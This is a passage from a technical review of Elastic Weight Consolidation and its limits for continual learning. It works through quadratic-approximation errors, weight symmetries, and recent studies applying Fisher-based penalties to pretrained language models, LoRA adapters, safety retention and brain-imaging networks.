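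*Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026) proposes reducing noise by moving each importance value partway towards the average of its layer. If the average is 0.5 and we move every value a tenth of the way, a value of 0 becomes 0.05 and a value of 2 becomes 1.85. Weights with a Fisher value of zero, which proved misleading in the Atari perturbation test, then get at least a weak penalty for changing. The paper takes the idea from empirical Bayes, which estimates a prior from the data, but cautions that the theory only motivates the method, because importance values are neither normally distributed nor equally noisy. Up to a constant factor, the method adds the same number to every Fisher value in a layer, as the Gaussian prior did before EWC dropped it.

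## 2020–2026: unfinished training, large weight changes and pretrained models

Even with exact Fisher values, the EWC penalty matches the old loss only if training on task A ended at a minimum and A's loss stays close to quadratic over the whole distance that task B moves the weights. The derivation assumes both conditions, but they are hard to defend for large pretrained models, whose training usually stops before a minimum and whose original data are often unavailable.

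### Stopping before the minimum

Suppose training on A stops where the loss has a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01 along one weight. Changing that weight by $\Delta$ changes A's loss by

$$0.1\,\Delta+0.005\,\Delta^2 .$$

EWC leaves out the linear term. A step of $+1$ raises the loss by 0.105 and a step of $-1$ lowers it by 0.095, but the penalty is 0.005 for both. The linear term is larger than the quadratic one for any change smaller than 20, so the omission matters over short distances, where a quadratic approximation should be most reliable.

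The error also affects where training on B ends. In this example, A's optimum is 10 below the anchor. If B's loss has the same curvature and its optimum is 10 above the anchor, the best compromise is the anchor, but EWC with $\lambda=1$ moves the weight up by 5. This raises A's loss by 0.625 and lowers B's by only 0.375. If B's optimum were also 10 below the anchor, EWC would move the weight only halfway to this shared optimum.

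Storing the average gradient would correct both errors and would take one more number per weight. A program that uses the dataset's labels for the Fisher values already computes the gradients it needs. But the correction extrapolates, so with a curvature of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it would place A's optimum 1,000 below the anchor. With a curvature of zero, there would be no optimum. Without the linear term, the penalty at least pulls towards weights that are known to work.

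*Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) treats EWC as a special case of a more general method that stores a second-order Taylor expansion of each old task's loss. The expansion includes the gradient, but Yin and colleagues drop it in their experiments because it is usually small at the end of a task. Dropping it is reasonable for the first task if training converged, but for later tasks it omits the slope that Huszár's corrected anchors restore.

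### How far the approximation reaches

Yin and colleagues also asked when a step of gradient descent on the approximate objective is guaranteed to lower the true loss over all $K$ tasks. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the current weights and the weights at the end of task $k$. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the stored Hessians, and let $\rho$ limit how quickly the true Hessians change with distance. With a small enough learning rate, the step lowers the true loss if the gradient of the approximate objective is larger than

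$$\frac1K\sum_{k<K}\left(\delta\,d_k+\rho\,d_k^2\right).$$

The first term comes from errors in measuring the curvature at the anchor, and the second from changes in the curvature away from it. If $\delta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 from the anchor, but 0.2 and 2 at a distance of 2. Far from the anchor, a better Hessian there removes only the smaller part of the possible error.

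The gradient of the approximate objective shrinks as training converges, so the condition eventually fails. Further training can then increase the true loss, though in practice it may not. Yin and colleagues construct a two-task example in which the true and approximate gradients point in opposite directions as soon as the condition fails.

Another of their results bounds the true loss on new examples. Part of the bound grows with the cube of the distance and does not shrink with more training examples. The same kind of bound can be checked on the earlier batch of 100 coin throws with 99 heads. At even odds, the quadratic approximation was too low by 53, while Taylor's theorem, using the largest third derivative of the loss, allows an error of up to 156. Halving the distance would cut this limit to an eighth.

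Such limits are loose, so they don't show that EWC must fail over long distances. Yin and colleagues defend the quadratic approximation by citing evidence that when a network has many more weights than it needs, its loss is well behaved and nearly convex around its minima. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had argued less precisely, expecting a solution to the new task to lie near the old one. Both arguments depend on how far the weights have to move to learn the new task.

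The experiments compared EWC with the Kronecker-factored penalty on three sequences of 20 tasks. The table gives average accuracy for different lengths of training.

| Benchmark | Epochs per task | No protection | EWC | Kronecker | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 1 | 59.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% | 96.8% |
| Permuted MNIST | 32 | 52.6% | 56.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | 1 | 41.9% | 47.7% | 69.1% | 97.2% |
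| Rotated MNIST | 32 | 46.6% | 62.4% | 81.9% | 97.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 1 | 29.6% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 62.6% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 32 | 38.0% | 44.0% | 59.9% | 62.6% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 128 | 30.9% | 37.0% | 53.1% | 62.6% |

Kronecker factors gave higher accuracy than EWC in every row, but took five to ten times as much computing time. Longer training reduced EWC's accuracy on permuted MNIST and, after 32 epochs, on CIFAR-100. According to the theory, this happens because training minimises an inaccurate objective too thoroughly. On CIFAR-100, even the Kronecker version lost 7 points between 32 and 128 epochs, as we would expect if the curvature changes with distance. But on rotated MNIST, EWC kept improving up to 32 epochs. Longer training brings each task closer to its optimum, which makes the linear term smaller, but it can also move the weights further, so theory alone doesn't determine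 the best stopping point.

### Symmetries

Some changes to a network's weights leave its outputs unchanged, however large the changes are, and a quadratic penalty cannot represent this. In the earlier example of a unit with incoming weight $u$, outgoing weight $v$ and loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$, the true loss is zero along the whole curve $uv=1$. The full quadratic around $(1,1)$ is zero along the straight line $u+v=2$, which touches the curve only at $(1,1)$. It therefore gives a penalty of 32.8 at $(10,0.1)$, where the true loss is still zero, and no penalty at $(2,0)$, where the true loss is 0.5.

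Reordering the hidden units in a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 400 units has more than $10^{868}$ orderings, so the exact posterior has at least that many identical copies of each mode (unless some units are duplicates), and the Laplace approximation covers only one of them.

These exact symmetries probably do less harm to EWC than one might expect from their number, because B's loss has the same symmetries as A's. Training on B starts from the anchor, and swapping two units or rescaling the weights around one doesn't reduce B's loss. For the unit above, small steps of gradient descent on any loss that depends only on $uv$ keep $u^2-v^2$ constant, so training that starts at $(1,1)$ never reaches another point on the curve $uv=1$. It moves towards points such as $(2,2)$, where the quadratic underestimates A's loss because the curvature changes along the way.

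### Why more data may not help

The usual argument for a Gaussian posterior is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose precision is the number of examples times the Fisher information, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times narrower. The theorem requires a fixed number of parameters, a single best setting of those parameters, and a Fisher matrix with no zero directions at that setting. The coin meets these conditions, but a network with symmetries doesn't. For the unit with target 1, more data narrow the posterior around the curve $uv=1$, but only the prior determines where on the curve the weights are likely to be.

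The problem is worse for a unit that task A does not need. Let its target be zero, so that the loss per example is $\frac12(uv)^2$, and suppose training has shrunk both weights to zero. Changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both to 1 raises it to 0.5. Every entry of the Hessian at $(0,0)$ is zero, so EWC doesn't protect either weight, however large $\lambda$ is. This could partly explain why noise in directions with no Fisher information still lowered the score in the Atari perturbation test.

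The posterior for this unit is shaped like a cross, with one arm along each axis. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each weight, we can calculate its width exactly:

| Examples | Standard deviation of $u$ | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.36 | 1 |

If the theorem applied, each row's standard deviation would be a tenth of the one above it. The true standard deviation falls much more slowly, and the Laplace approximation's doesn't change at all, because the only curvature at the mode comes from the prior. More data therefore don't make the Gaussian more accurate in this example.

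### Pretrained models and substitute data

Developers typically stop training a large language model once they have used a planned amount of text or computing power, often while the loss is still falling. People who later adapt the model to a new language or subject can rarely obtain the original training documents, so they have to estimate the Fisher values from a substitute dataset.

Using substitute data introduces its own linear term, because even if pretraining had reached a minimum of its own loss, the weights would generally not be at a minimum of the loss on the substitute data. The Fisher values can also underestimate the importance of weights used for tasks missing from the substitute data. If it contains only English exam questions, for example, a weight that matters mainly for writing code may look unimportant.

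Chaudhry and colleagues justify the penalty as an approximation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. This avoids the linear term because the divergence is never negative and is zero at the old weights, so its gradient there is zero whether or not training had finished. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses the same approximation to analyse how further training weakens a model's safety behaviour. It equates the divergence with lost performance by assuming that the original model was already optimal for the skill in question. If the model was not optimal, the penalty preserves its mistakes along with its skills. In the example with a slope of 0.1, the penalty would resist the step of $-1$ that improves A.

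Memory is a practical obstacle. For a model with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, the anchor and the Fisher values take 14 GB each, on top of 14 GB for the model itself. The extra 28 GB could hold about 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of plain English text, at roughly four bytes per token. Text for replay can stay on disk until it is used, while the penalty uses every anchor and Fisher value at every update.

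### Teaching Gemma 2 Lithuanian

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all the weights of a 2-billion-parameter language model from Google. They trained it on a tenth of the Lithuanian text in CulturaX, a collection of web pages. They computed the Fisher values on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with the dataset's own answers as labels. They tested the model on seven benchmarks in both English and Lithuanian.

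Without a penalty, accuracy dropped sharply, and even in Lithuanian it often fell below the original model's. With EWC, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved on five of them in Lithuanian. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that protecting weights involved in general knowledge also helped the model use that knowledge in Lithuanian.

The result depended on a very large $\lambda$. They tried zero and five values from $10^2$ to $10^{12}$. The model kept its ability to solve school mathematics problems only above about $10^6$, and it hardly changed above about $10^{11}$. Of the values they tried, only $10^9$ lies between these limits. If $\lambda$ were the ratio of old data to new, as in the derivation, a value of $10^9$ with a million new tokens would imply $10^{15}$ old ones, far more than any pretraining collection contains. Very small Fisher values, for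 instance from confident answers, could partly explain why $\lambda$ had to be so large.

The study compared EWC only with unpenalised training, so it doesn't show whether the Fisher values were necessary. A uniform penalty, a lower learning rate or some replayed English text might have worked as well. The Fisher values were estimated from MMLU, which was also one of the seven benchmarks, so part of the evaluation used the same data. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the approach with other methods and that estimating the Fisher values from MMLU needs a theoretical justification.

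### Medical text and replay

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, compared EWC with replay. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of medical text. They used 50,000 general documents as a substitute for the pretraining data.

All the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to reduce the computing resources needed for training. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a change to it as the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

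In the table, perplexity measures how badly the model predicts unseen medical text, so lower is better. The original model's perplexity was 9.5. The other two columns give the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of medical questions and on five general benchmarks.

| Training | Medical perplexity | Medical questions | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen medical text | 7.6 | +0.2 | −3.5 |
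| EWC | 7.8 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Replay of general text | 8.3 | −2.6 | −0.9 |
| Fisher-guided selection | 6.2 | +5.5 | −0.4 |

LoRA alone did not prevent forgetting (first row). EWC removed 60% of the forgetting and kept about 90% of the improvement in perplexity. The table doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' claim that EWC severely limited adaptation. The difference of 0.6 points on medical questions is small compared with the standard errors of 2 to 4 points for each set of questions.

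Replay showed less forgetting than EWC only because of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where replay scored 58.3% and EWC scored 54.2%. EWC did slightly better on average on the other four benchmarks, and it also learned more about medicine. This is one of the more favourable results for EWC, but the main comparison includes only one EWC result, and the paper's larger test on an 8-billion-parameter model does not include EWC.

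The paper's own method uses Fisher information to choose the training documents and adds no penalty. It computes each candidate document's gradient and scales it in two ways, one emphasising weights with large Fisher values and the other those with small ones. It then selects documents whose scaled gradients are large and point in many different directions. Replacing the Fisher values with equal numbers reduced the gain on medical questions from 5.5 to 1.5 points and increased forgetting from 0.4 to 2.5, so the values did contain useful information.

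But the method gives higher scores to documents with large gradients along the weights that EWC would protect from change, so its success is not evidence for EWC's penalty. When Zhao and colleagues removed that part of the score, forgetting rose to 5.0 points. One explanation is that such documents train abilities the model already has, which would make the method closer to replay than to EWC.

### A Laplace penalty on adapters

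In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) applied the Laplace penalty directly to LoRA's two matrices. This nearly eliminates the memory problem, because the penalty needs values only for the adapters. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on school mathematics and measured forgetting on three benchmarks of common sense and science. They estimated the Fisher values from one batch of each of those benchmarks.

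The table gives average accuracy over three runs. For each penalty, one value of $\lambda$ favours retention and the other favours learning.

| Method | Old benchmarks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Uniform L2, for retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Laplace, for retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Uniform L2, for learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Laplace, for learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |

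With the settings for learning, the Laplace penalty and a uniform one performed about equally. The Fisher values mattered more with the settings for retention, where the Laplace penalty scored less than a point lower on the old benchmarks and 5.6 points higher in mathematics. The mathematics scores varied by several points between runs, so this advantage is promising but uncertain. MIGU, which updates only weights connected to strongly active outputs and uses no curvature, reached 63.8% and 25.3%, about the same as the Laplace penalty with the settings for learning.

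The substitute data worked better than one would expect from the theory. Fisher values computed on WinoGrande alone or ARC alone reduced forgetting on all three benchmarks, and using more batches made little difference. Sliwa and colleagues propose that developers publish a Laplace approximation with each model, so that others could use curvature from the real pretraining data without access to the data. This would remove the need for substitute data but would not solve the problem of unfinished training.

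Kronecker factors did not improve on the diagonal version, although they had in earlier results on small networks. Sliwa and colleagues attribute this partly to LoRA's structure, which reduces the Kronecker version to a simpler approximation of the curvature over the full weight matrix.

LoRA has the same degeneracy as an unused unit. At the start, $B$ is zero and $A$ is random, so the adapter has no effect. The gradient with respect to $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, so $A$'s Fisher values are all zero and only $B$ is protected. Suppose the adapter is a single product $ba$ that starts at $a=1$, $b=0$. Moving to $a=1$, $b=0.5$ changes the model's weight by 0.5, and moving to $a=4$, $b=0.5$ changes it by 2. The penalty is the same for both moves, but the second increases the old loss 16 times as much if that loss is quadratic in the model's weight. Zhao and colleagues avoided zero gradients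 by training the adapters briefly on medical text before computing the Fisher values, but those values then come from a model that has already begun to change.

### Safety training and brain scans

Training a language model on new data can also make it forget to refuse harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured this by the share of harmful prompts the model answered. They tested EWC and five other continual learning methods by training three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, sentiment classification and programming.

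The continual learning methods consistently kept this share lower than ordinary training did. The best was Dark Experience Replay, which stores some of the safety examples with the original model's outputs and trains the new model to reproduce them. In this setting, the company adapting the model has its own safety data, so neither EWC nor replay needs a substitute. Alssum and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into the new data. These contradict the safety examples, just as the labels "cat" and "dog" contradicted each other in the earlier picture example, so even exact Bayesian updating would not solve that problem.

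A network can also forget more with EWC than without it. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, pretrained a network to reconstruct brain scans, on more than 425,000 scans and images derived from them. They then trained it in turn on scans from healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and brain tumours. They measured forgetting by the fall in peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how accurately the network reproduces each point's brightness. With single-channel scans, the ratio fell by up to 10.2 decibels with EWC and 5.9 without it. With two-channel scans, the falls were 12.1 and 3.0 decibels. A method that froze the most important parts of the network kept the fall below 1 decibel in both cases.

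With single-channel scans, EWC and unprotected training scored almost the same on structural similarity (0.835 and 0.829), the measure the network was trained to maximise. The penalty approximates only the training loss, so a network can still do well on that loss while getting worse on other measures of quality. The tumour scans, which differed most from the earlier ones, caused the largest drops in performance, as we would expect if the quadratic approximation gets worse as the weights move further from their earlier values. However, Mamalakis and colleagues did not test that explanation, and poorly chosen penalty settings could have had the same effect.

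Wiest obtained a better result with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a sequence of language tasks. Compared with unprotected training, EWC raised the final score from 57.6% to 59.7% and reduced forgetting from 11.4 to 7.6 points. He did not compare EWC with replay.
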